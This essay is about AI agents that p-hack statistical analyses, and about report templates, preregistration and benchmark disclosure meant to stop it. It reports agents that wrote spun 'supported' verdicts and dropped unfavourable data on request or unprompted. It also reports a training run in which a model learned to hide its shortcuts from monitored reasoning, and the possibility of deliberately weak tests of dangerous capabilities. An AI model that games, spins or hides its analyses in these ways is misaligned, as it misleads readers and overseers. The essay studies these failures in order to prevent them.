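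Ordinary employees make such requests too. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a company whose staff use an agent to analyse A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users see different versions of a product. One employee asked whether the new version was significantly better in any seven-day period. Another pointed out that the result would become significant without a certain date, and asked for valid reasons to remove that date. Such prompts occasionally worked, and in a number of sessions the agent recommended dropping unfavourable days without being asked. The company hasn't published how often this happens, but these cases show that the pressure in the experiments also occurs in real work.

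### When the verdict moves and the estimates don't

Alizadeh and colleagues got the most important result for reporting templates from a third prompt, in which they told the agents to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

| | Estimates that were significantly negative | Runs that concluded "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral prompt | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
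| Claude Code, told to seek support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral prompt | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to seek support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Significantly negative estimates favour the hypothesis. Claude Code's share of these rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance, while the share of its verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. The agent changed its methods a good deal, such as by using ordinary linear regression in 22% of its models, down from 60%, but these changes didn't produce a very different set of estimates.

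The verdict could change so much because a neutral Claude Code run already contained some support for the hypothesis. About ten of its roughly 53 estimates were significantly negative. An agent that weighed all the estimates would usually conclude that the hypothesis had failed, but an agent trying to support it could cite those ten.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to missing decision rules. Eleven of the 20 neutral plans included a rule, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. When the agent was instructed to seek support, only eight plans did. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell further, from ten to two. The agent openly weakened a rule in only three runs. In one of them, it counted the hypothesis as supported because 16 of 18 effects pointed in the right direction, whether or not they were significant.

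Missing decision rules can't be the whole explanation, because the number of plans without one rose only from 9 to 12. In the neutral runs, none of the 11 plans with a rule led to a verdict of support. The runs told to seek support produced 18 such verdicts. At most 12 can have come from plans without a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 plans with a rule also led to support. A decision rule seems to restrain an agent much less if the agent writes it after learning which answer the user wants.

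Codex behaved differently. Its neutral plans contained no decision rules, and its plans contained three when it was told to seek support. It also more often used rules that accept either of two results, which give the hypothesis two chances to pass, but its verdicts hardly changed. With only 20 runs per condition and one dataset, this doesn't establish that Codex is the safer agent in general, and newer models have since replaced both agents.

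Suppose the app company's template has one row for hospital admissions and, below it, an empty box marked "Conclusion". If the company asks for findings that support the app, the agent can fill in every cell correctly and write in the box that the app reduces admissions, even if the figures don't show this. An inspector who checked only the cells would find nothing wrong.

Human authors do this too when they put spin on a non-significant result. In the study of 73 teams, the share of test results that favoured the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. But a single sentence in an agent's prompt can change the conclusion in nearly every run, and readers of the report don't normally see the prompt.

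The template would still help by replacing the 53 estimates with a single main one, so the agent could no longer present the ten favourable estimates as the main result. It would also put the conclusion directly below a confidence interval that includes no effect, though spin swayed even trained clinicians who could see the main result.

### What cheap search does to preregistration

The *p-hacking-skills* package includes a simulated dataset in which a policy has no effect, and 25,920 defensible ways to analyse it. An ordinary computer program runs them all in about 12 seconds. A statistician who needed ten minutes for each would take more than two working years. The program finds 1,268 significant results, or 4.9%, about the share expected by chance. The lowest p-value is 0.001.

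A dishonest analyst does not need to try every specification to find a significant result. Another search in the package starts from a planned analysis, adjusts one choice at a time toward significance and stops at the first significant result. It found one in 64% of datasets with no effect, after trying about 25 specifications. A person could do that in an afternoon, and some surely have. AI agents remove that work, and with it the time to have second thoughts. They can also search when nobody intended them to, as Kucharski's example shows.

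The blogger dyb, in *editorial screening when science is cheap*, summarises a study of economics papers, which estimates that such searches are now about 170 times cheaper. Journals have often asked authors for a few robustness checks, assuming that a false result would fail some of them. If an agent can quickly find a false result that passes, editors can no longer learn much from the checks.

How easier searching affects preregistration depends on whether the data already exist. In the app trial, no agent can search through hospital admissions that haven't happened yet. If the company registers its plan before the first patient enrols, the plan rules out the other specifications. Such a plan becomes more valuable as searching gets easier, because readers have more reason to distrust a result without one.

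Economists using existing government records could always look at the results before registering a plan, but an agent can now search thousands of specifications in a morning. In the simulated dataset, the statistically significant specification closest to the planned one differs from it in only three choices: how to define the outcome, which fixed differences between groups to adjust for, and how to group observations when calculating uncertainty. Any economist could defend all three in a plan, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that the researcher saw the results before writing it.

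A long, detailed plan used to be some evidence of care because it took so much work to write. An AI agent can draft one in minutes, including a plausible reason for every choice. Brodeur and colleagues found an advantage for articles with plans. If that advantage came partly from the kind of researcher who was willing to write a plan, it may shrink once anyone can produce one easily.

Running trials before registering is even easier when an AI model is part of the study itself. Many researchers now use language models to classify texts, and slightly different instructions can give different classifications. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) warns that researchers could keep changing the prompt until the output supports their conclusion, perhaps without realising they are doing anything wrong. The paper notes that this closely resembles p-hacking but happens before there is a dataset to analyse.

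*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tests whether 11 combinations of prompts and settings can create false effects. In one task, models had to label reviews as written by people or by AI, though all the reviews counted as human-written. A researcher could try all 11 combinations, register the one that found the most AI writing and then run the study. The registration date would be accurate, and the study would follow its plan exactly. The paper proposes registering the study for a model that nobody can try out yet.

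A presenter can also run an agent several times, each time with no memory of earlier attempts, and choose which report to publish. Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% of its neutral runs. If that rate holds and the runs are independent, someone who repeats the neutral prompt ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one report in favour. For Codex, which supported the hypothesis in 15% of its neutral runs, the chance is 80%. The presenter could then publish the favourable report with the prompt, as proof of having asked a fair question. A plan that fixes the outcome and the test but not the number of runs would allow this.

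Reruns also help anyone who wants to check a report. Gunsilius and colleagues could make AI agents forget their results and start again, which is impossible with a human statistician, and they use the reruns to correct p-values. Jessica expects AI reviewers to test papers far more thoroughly than human reviewers have time to. Whether easier search helps presenters or readers more may depend on who has to hand over the data, the prompt and the record of earlier runs.

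The company's own statistician may not notice if the agent makes a questionable choice. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this kind of oversight with 50 specialists in causal analysis, each working with a coding agent. For several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, without the specialists knowing. They followed the agent's preference on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were defensible, but a report by these specialists would present the agent's choices as their own.

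## Writing a template for an AI system's report, and testing it

Suppose the app company plans to give its trial data to a coding agent and publish the agent's report. A good template would leave the agent almost nothing to decide about the main result. It would also have a separate section for anything else the agent finds, so readers know which results came from searching the data.

### Who writes the template and what it fixes

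The company shouldn't write the template, because it could choose the outcome most likely to make its app look good. The agent shouldn't write it either, since Claude Code's own decision rules did little to restrain it once it was prompted for support. A health service considering paying for the app would be a better designer, because it loses money if the report is too favorable. But it might care more about its budget than about patients, so it should involve some patients too.

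The health service finishes the template before the first patient enrols. The template specifies the outcome, time point, comparison and denominator, and a statistician writes the program that will calculate the results. The health service publishes the program's hash so that anyone can check later whether the program has changed. The agent can prepare the data and run the program but can't edit the program. If the company runs the agent ten times in the hope of a better answer, it gets the same table each time, as long as the prepared data are the same.

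Preparing the data can involve judgment, though. Hospital notes may not make clear whether a night under observation was an admission, and an AI model may have to decide thousands of such cases. Before the model reads the notes, the health service should remove any sign of who had the app and fix the model's prompt and settings, which are now part of the analysis.

Vaccaro proposes a template that covers these settings. It is for experiments in which AI models are the participants, such as tests of whether they share human biases, but most of its fields also suit an AI analyst. Researchers have to give:

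- the exact version of the model, and the date they used it, because a provider can change a model without changing its name
- the full text of every prompt, since small changes in wording can change the answers
- the settings that control randomness, and the limits on time, text length and retries
- the rule for answers that the model refuses to give or garbles
- the primary outcome, the test and the decision rule
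- the history of pilot work, including how many prompts and which models they tried

To show why these fields matter, Vaccaro tested whether AI models show anchoring, the human tendency to make estimates too close to a number just seen. The test combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. Results ranged from below zero to above 1 on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher could therefore choose specifications that make AI models look either as prone to anchoring as people or immune to it.

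Some of this spread reflects real differences, because a model may be prone to anchoring on one question and not on another. Vaccaro offers the test as an illustration and hasn't tested whether the template changes what researchers report. But the example shows that "we found the effect in three models" means little unless the reader knows how many models the researchers tried.

The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because expense no longer discourages people from searching for a favorable result. Vaccaro seems right to me about readers who see only the final paper. Readers who can cheaply rerun the experiment in many versions need a preregistered plan less, but few will do that.

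The pilot history is the weakest field, since Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie in it. The agent's own account isn't reliable either. The health service should therefore keep the data on its own computer, which logs every run automatically, including failed and abandoned ones. The log is complete only if the company has no copy of the data elsewhere. In the app trial, hospitals could send their records directly to the health service, and the company could receive its copy only after the report is public.

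### Committing to a model that nobody has tried

The company may have tried dozens of prompts for reading hospital notes before it proposed one for the template. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, by Maria Thomas, Kristina Gligorić and Nihar Shah, describes a way to remove the benefit of such a search. Researchers first use current models as much as they like to choose a prompt and settings. They then register both, along with a rule for which future models will qualify, and run the study on the first qualifying model released after that.

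The rule for choosing models has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new model qualifies. It might list the eligible companies, a maximum price and a minimum score on some test. It should also specify when to replace a model that returns too many unusable answers with the next one.

Thomas and colleagues tried this with 20 models and their 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In one task, the models labelled the human-written peer reviews. In the other, they compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs. A combination counted as manipulated if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

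| Test | Manipulated combinations | No false effect on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |
| Both tasks, first model released after registration | 7 | 6 (85.7%) |

The last row is the fairest test, because the researchers registered it on 25 March 2026, six days before the release of Grok 4.20, the model they used. But it has only seven cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 97%.

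The false effects were also small. With 100 pairs of diaries, a result of 53% could easily be chance, and statistical significance would require 59%. In the full results for the diaries, only 44 of 184 usable combinations reached 53%, so a combination picked at random would have fallen short of 53% 76% of the time, about as often as the manipulated ones did on the next model. The protocol seems to work by cancelling the benefit of the search.

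Waiting for a new model without registering anything wouldn't have helped. Grok 4.20 produced five false effects, four of them with settings that had looked harmless on the previous model. A researcher who was free to search after its release could have reported any of the five.

A cunning researcher can improve the odds a little by registering the settings that have produced the largest or most frequent false effects, but the protocol still stopped at least 60% of these attempts. It also found real effects about as often as a repeat with the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. But these results come from only two tasks, each with 100 yes-or-no questions. A prompt that openly asks for a certain answer may work as well on the next model as on the last, and a researcher could secretly register several plans and reveal only one.

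### The form, filled in

The health service also chooses the wording of the verdict in advance, by writing one sentence for each possible result. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference in admissions is entirely within 5 per 1,000 of zero, the program prints that the app makes no important difference. Otherwise, it prints "reduces" if the whole interval is on the side of fewer admissions, "increases" if the whole interval is on the side of more admissions, and "inconclusive" if the interval includes zero. The order matters because an interval from 4 fewer to 1 fewer admissions per 1,000 would fit both "no important difference" and "reduces".

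Writing these rules also shows that the trial is too small for the program ever to print "no important difference". With 2,000 patients and admissions this common, the interval is about 22 per 1,000 wide, and narrowing it enough would take nearly 10,000 patients. The health service would want to know this before the trial starts.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | At least one hospital admission within 12 months of assignment | Health service, before enrolment |
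| Comparison | Usual care with the app, against usual care alone | Health service, before enrolment |
| Who counts | Everyone assigned | Health service, before enrolment |
| Admissions | 12 of 1,000 with the app, 20 of 1,000 without | Program |
| Patients with unknown outcome | None in either group | Program |
| Difference per 1,000 | 8 fewer (19 fewer to 3 more) | Program |
| Risk ratio | 0.60 (0.29 to 1.22) | Program |
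| **Verdict** | **Inconclusive: compared with usual care alone, the app may prevent admissions or cause them** | Program |
| Secondary outcome: unplanned care contacts | 90 of 1,000 with the app, 120 of 1,000 without; 30 fewer (57 fewer to 3 fewer) | Program |
| Agent runs | 1 planned, 1 logged | Health service's computer |
| Comment, up to 50 words | "Hospital records also covered the 300 patients who dropped out." | Agent |
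| Exploratory findings | On a separate page | Agent |

If a result is missing, the program fills in the value least favorable to the company, as Kasy and Spiess recommend. For example, if ten patients with the app had no hospital records, the program would count all ten as admitted, which gives 22 admissions with the app and 20 without it.

The comment box is the only free-text field on the page. The agent may use it to explain how it handled the data, such as how it dealt with duplicate records, but not to describe the app's effect. Without this restriction, an agent told to find support could write its own verdict there.

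### What to do with exploratory findings

The agent may search the data as it likes for the separate page, and it might find something important, such as a fall in overdoses. The page has no verdict line. Beside each finding, the health service's computer adds the number of analyses recorded in the log.

The template should have a fixed cell for the p-value corrected for the number of tests, and someone other than the agent should calculate it. Letting the agent do it would be simpler but doesn't work well. Gunsilius and colleagues found that GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests when it analysed data on minimum wages, and its correction raised a p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. In simulated trials with no real effects, agents often calculated a corrected p-value but put it at the start of only 7% to 25% of their significant reports.

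Gunsilius and colleagues' own method, selective replay, can supply that figure by rerunning the agent:

1. The agent analyses the full data once and reports a p-value. The health service saves the code for that analysis.
2. A computer draws many random subsamples, each with perhaps a tenth of the patients, and runs the saved code on each one. It sorts the subsamples into a favourable pile, where the p-value is at least as low as the original, and an unfavourable pile with the rest.
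3. Fresh copies of the agent get the original prompt and one subsample each, from both piles. Each copy chooses its own analysis and states what it tested.
4. Each copy then compares its analysis with the original one and reports whether they match. This gives the share of copies that made the original choice in each pile.

Call the original p-value *p*, the share of matches in the favourable pile *a*, and the share in the unfavourable pile *b*. The corrected p-value is:

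*p* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

If there were no real effect, a result at least this good would turn up with probability *p*, and the agent would then report this analysis with probability *a*. The numerator is therefore how often the agent would report this analysis with a result at least this good, and the denominator is how often it would report this analysis with any result. If the agent makes the same choice whatever the results are, *a* equals *b* and the p-value doesn't change.

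In the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.0123. It made the same choice in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). The formula's numerator is 0.0123 × 0.158, or about 0.0019, and its denominator is about 0.065, so the corrected p-value is 0.03 and the finding remains statistically significant.

When a treatment has no effect, most findings that it does should not survive replay. In the simulated employment programme, replay cut GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, almost exactly the intended rate. On data from three real experiments, with a fake treatment that couldn't have had any effect, replay cut the rate from 97.1% to 5.9%.

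Replay also misses some real effects that a planned test would have detected. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a real rise in employment of 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time and replay 49%. With a rise of 9.6 points, the detection rates were 99% and 88%. Replay is therefore a poor substitute for naming a primary outcome, but it is useful for results that nobody planned to look for.

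It has other limits. The correction covers only the agent's choices, so if somebody at the company reads a first report and rewords the prompt, the corrected p-value is too low. It relies on the agents to describe their analyses truthfully and to recognise a match. It needs data from independent people or groups, which rules out, for example, a single series of monthly figures. It also takes many runs for each finding, 640 per trial in the larger simulation and 3,000 for the minimum-wage data. Even with 640 runs, replay never reproduced the original analysis in 19 of the 99 simulated trials, so it couldn't estimate a correction for them.

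The agent also has to behave on small samples much as it does on the full data. In the app trial, a subsample of 200 patients would contain about three admissions. An agent that saw so few might ignore admissions, so its choices would reveal little about what it does with all 32. Replay would work better for unplanned contacts, because each subsample would contain about 21.

### Trying to mislead through the form

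The company can try to get a more flattering report either after it knows the results or earlier, while the health service is still drafting the template.

| What the company wants | After the results | While drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned contacts as the main result | Blocked | Gets through, but readers can still see admissions |
| Admissions at three months | Blocked | Gets through |
| A comparison with no reminders | Blocked | Gets through unless the designer knows better |
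| A stronger verdict | Blocked in the verdict line, possible in the comment | Gets through if the designer accepts a weak rule |

During drafting, the company can persuade the health service to make unplanned contacts the primary outcome by arguing that admissions are too rare. The program will then print that the app reduces unplanned contacts, and nothing in the form will prevent this.

A row for each part of the composite would limit the damage. The row for admissions would still show 12 against 20, and another would show 78 against 100 for patients whose most serious contact was an emergency visit or a call. The interval for that second difference runs from 47 fewer per 1,000 to 3 more, so neither row is conclusive by itself.

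The choice of follow-up period can change what the program prints. Suppose that 10 patients without the app and 2 with it went into hospital in the first three months, and 10 more in each group did over the next nine months. At three months the difference is 8 fewer per 1,000, with an interval from 15 fewer to 1 fewer, and the program would print "reduces". At twelve months the difference is the same, but the additional admissions in both groups make it more uncertain, so the program prints "inconclusive". If the company asks for a three-month follow-up after seeing these results, it is too late. If it asks at the start, because it knows from a pilot that people soon ignore the app, the form will accept it. A field for pilot history would expose the reason, but only if the company fills it in honestly.

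The company may propose no reminders as the comparator, even though most patients already get texts from their pharmacy. The verdict will then say "compared with no reminders", which is accurate but easy to overlook. The health service would probably object because it knows what its pharmacies do, but a designer who didn't know would accept the comparator.

The company could also agree to a comparison with usual care, recruit patients only from pharmacies that don't send texts, and still write "usual care" on the form. To catch this, the template also needs the share of patients in each group who got text reminders. If the form shows 0% where the health service expected 80%, the comparison isn't with usual care.

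Even if the company tells the agent to find support for the app, the verdict line stays the same because the agent doesn't write it. The agent could still write "an encouraging trend" in the comment box. A simple program can reject a comment that contains a percentage or the word "significant", but listing every hopeful phrase is hard, so a person should read the comment too.

A company could ask at the start for a different decision rule that prints "reduces" whenever the risk ratio is below 1. The program would then print "reduces" about half the time for an app that has no effect. Anyone who reads the template before the trial can spot this problem, which is a good reason to publish the template in advance.

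### Why training an agent to follow the form could backfire

A developer might prefer to train an agent to report honestly instead of relying on frozen programs and logs. But if the training rewards the agent for reporting no departures from the plan and penalises it for admitting them, the agent could learn either to follow the plan or to stop reporting departures.

Google saw something similar by accident. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the case, and Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without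 mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run with the drop was small and wasn't part of any released model, and even at its end the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts. Written reasoning also differs from a report to a reader.

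If the developer rewards low numbers in the template's field for analyses tried, the agent may learn to write a low number regardless of how many it ran. Rewarding entries that match the log would be safer, because an agent that ran 53 analyses would then gain by writing 53. The agent could still underreport if it learns which actions the log misses. To check for this, the developer could keep a second, more complete log during some of the tests and compare the agent's reports with it.

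## Templates for AI developers' reports on their own models

Companies that build AI models also publish reports on how well those models perform. The usual evidence is a score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. A developer has more freedom than the app company had with its trial, because the developer can rerun a benchmark with different settings in an afternoon and choose which score to publish.

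### What a score leaves open

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 50% on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The model solved 200 of them. Another 100 tasks wouldn't run properly on the developer's computers, so the developer left them out and divided by 400. With all 500 tasks in the denominator, the score is 40%.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If the model has a 40% chance of solving each task on each attempt, and the developer counts a task as solved when any of five attempts works, the expected score is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. But if the model always solves the same 200 tasks and never the others, extra attempts don't raise the score. A reader therefore can't convert a five-attempt score into a one-attempt score without more data.

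*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In its invented example, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions. With additional supporting software, higher limits on time and text, and the best of five answers, it averages 63.7%, and its highest score is 81.9%.

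A form can prevent much of this confusion if its entries are precise enough for a stranger to repeat the test.

| Choice | Vague entry | Precise entry |
|---|---|---|
| Subset | "A selection of tasks" | All 500 tasks; those that wouldn't run count as failures |
| Prompt | "Standard prompt" | The full text, including any worked examples |
| Attempts | "Best result" | One attempt per task, averaged over ten runs |
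| Tools | "With tools" | Code execution on, web search off, 30 minutes per task |
| Scoring rule | "Accuracy" | The program must pass every test; refusals count as failures |

Developers usually want high scores, but in a test of dangerous abilities a low score looks better. A company can get a low score by making little effort to bring out the model's full ability, or by testing only a version with safeguards that make it refuse. The form therefore also needs fields for which safeguards were active and what the testers did to get around them.

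### What Evaluation Cards found

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database that collects benchmark results and shows readers which details are missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. It also records what each score measures. For example, a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a version of the benchmark in a collection by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

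The database checks whether each entry has the minimum information needed to repeat the test. For an ordinary benchmark, the only required fields are the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Even so, 96.5% of entries lack at least one required field. For tests of AI agents, the plan and the limits on the agent's work are missing from every entry. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside testers reported on, the outside testers filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers filled in none.

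Documentation of the benchmarks is also thin. The median benchmark has entries for three of the database's 28 fields, or 10.7%. Part of this gap may come from the database, because it had matching documentation records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. A setting that a developer published in a long PDF could also count as missing if nobody had entered it in the database. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to public reporting, but their figures can't fully separate what developers left out from what is missing only from the database.

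Readers can rarely compare a developer's score with anyone else's, because only one party has reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporter, but in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups of results in which different organisations had reported the same metric. The paper's introduction gives only the 51.9%, although the results section gives both figures. The threshold also doesn't account for chance variation, which may explain some of these differences.

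Evaluation Cards mostly leave out what testers decided before they ran a test. Reuel and colleagues wanted a form that software could fill in from existing publications, because people seldom adopt forms that create extra work. Publications usually don't record pilot runs and advance commitments, so the paper assigns them to separate preregistration systems. The form has a field for a link to a preregistration, but it is filled in 0.0% of the time.

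That is a reasonable way to get a form adopted, but it leaves the most useful protection against selection to systems that AI developers hardly use. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that publication venues for AI research don't require preregistration. NeurIPS, a major AI conference, held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few papers compared with the main conference.

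### Who writes the forms and who checks them

The best-known format is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card describes what a model is for, how its developer tested it and how well it performs, preferably with separate results for different groups of people. The developer chooses the measures and can fill in the card after seeing the scores, and no outside body has to check it.

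STREAM is much stricter about detail. It has 28 criteria, and a report gets one point for each it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. To get full credit, a developer that used only part of a benchmark must state the size of the original and explain how it chose that part. McCaslin and colleagues, who mostly work at research groups outside the AI companies, consulted 23 experts, including some from those companies. Any outsider can score a report, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three developers' reports.

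STREAM also covers the thresholds for judging a result. In one of its model answers, a developer has registered in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against a dangerous ability. But a developer that picked the threshold after seeing the score can still get full credit on this criterion by admitting it. STREAM requires the number of runs behind the reported figures, which may be smaller than the number that took place, so a developer that ran a test 30 times and reported ten of the runs could write "ten". McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed.

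The European Union's AI Act requires documentation from developers of general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice (2025), written by independent experts for the European Commission, describes one way to comply. Its model documentation form covers details such as size, training data and energy use. For the most capable models, developers who sign the code must also send the Commission's AI Office a safety report. The report must explain how they ran and scored their tests, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random samples are harder to cherry-pick than the single example that STREAM requires, although five are unlikely to include a rare failure.

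Developers that sign the code must also define levels of risk in advance and decide which they will accept. This leaves them less freedom to reinterpret the results, but they write the definitions themselves and choose many of the tests.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous abilities. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. The law doesn't prescribe a table of results or a set of benchmarks. A developer can change its framework but must publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days.

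SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Because the ban covers misleading statements, it could apply to a report in which every number is correct. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but would first have to learn what the report left out.

| Format | Who wrote it | What it fixes before the results | Who checks it |
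|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Researchers, mostly at Google | Nothing | No assigned checker |
| STREAM | Researchers, with advice from companies and others | Nothing, but developers must disclose whether thresholds came first | Any outsider, using the scoring guide |
| Evaluation Cards | A coalition of researchers | Nothing, but there is a field for a preregistration link | Software that flags missing fields |
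| EU code | Independent experts, for the Commission | Levels of acceptable risk, set by the developer | The AI Office |
| SB 53 | California's legislature | Risk thresholds, set by the developer | The attorney general |

None of these formats fixes the benchmark, subset, prompt and number of attempts before a developer tests its model. The two legal formats come closest to setting a plan in advance, but for the thresholds rather than the tests.

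### Private tests before a public score

Even a complete form describes only the model the developer chose to publish. Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a public ranking.

Some developers could privately test several variants of a model on the site and publish only the score they liked. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. The number alone doesn't show how much Meta gained, since some variants may have been ordinary steps in development.

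Picking the highest-scoring variant can inflate the reported score even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 equally good variants are tested, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will then be about 20 points above that variant's true level on average. A form with the correct model name, prompt and number of votes would not reveal this.

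The site's operators disputed some of the paper's figures and defended testing before release as useful and open to all developers. Developers do need to test their models while building them. The operators could discard the private votes and collect new ones for the published model, which would remove the part of the winning score that was due to luck. Variants that the developer had tailored to voters' tastes, such as a liking for long or cheerful answers, would still have an advantage.

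Singh and colleagues recommended a limit on private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores. Both rules are practical because the website already records every variant tested there. When a developer tests variants on its own computers, outsiders have no such record.

### Evidence that only the evaluator sees

Developers can have good reasons to leave evidence out of a public safety report. A detailed account of the gaps in a company's monitoring, for example, could help someone exploit them. But readers can't tell whether a missing passage would have changed their minds. STREAM's remedy is for developers to show sensitive details to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report.

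Anthropic published its *Risk Report* in August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a private version that contained evidence missing from the public one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts.

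In the same report, Anthropic had to say whether AI was speeding up its research enough to be a warning sign. The threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress, and the public version said the company had not reached it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

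"Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately described the central estimate, and the public version added that the company was less confident in this judgment. But it did not show how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. A form with cells for the estimate and its range would have shown the uncertainty. Under a verdict rule like the health service's, the verdict would have been "inconclusive" if the range included 2.

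Anthropic had also changed the threshold since the previous report, and disclosed this in a section on changes to its safety policy. As with a changed outcome measure in a trial, it matters whether the change came before or after the estimates were made.

Outside reviewers can't always publish what they learn. METR had wide access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

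METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A field for such a statement would be useful in any template, because readers would learn whether the reviewer's conclusions depend on evidence withheld from them.

Access to private material can also reveal simple mistakes. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. The survey was small, so one answer mattered more than usual. It was part of the argument that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence, but found the report's own evidence inadequate.

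All of this depends on the reviewer's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic over the survey and the threshold, but Anthropic decided what METR could see and how much of the evidence it could publish.
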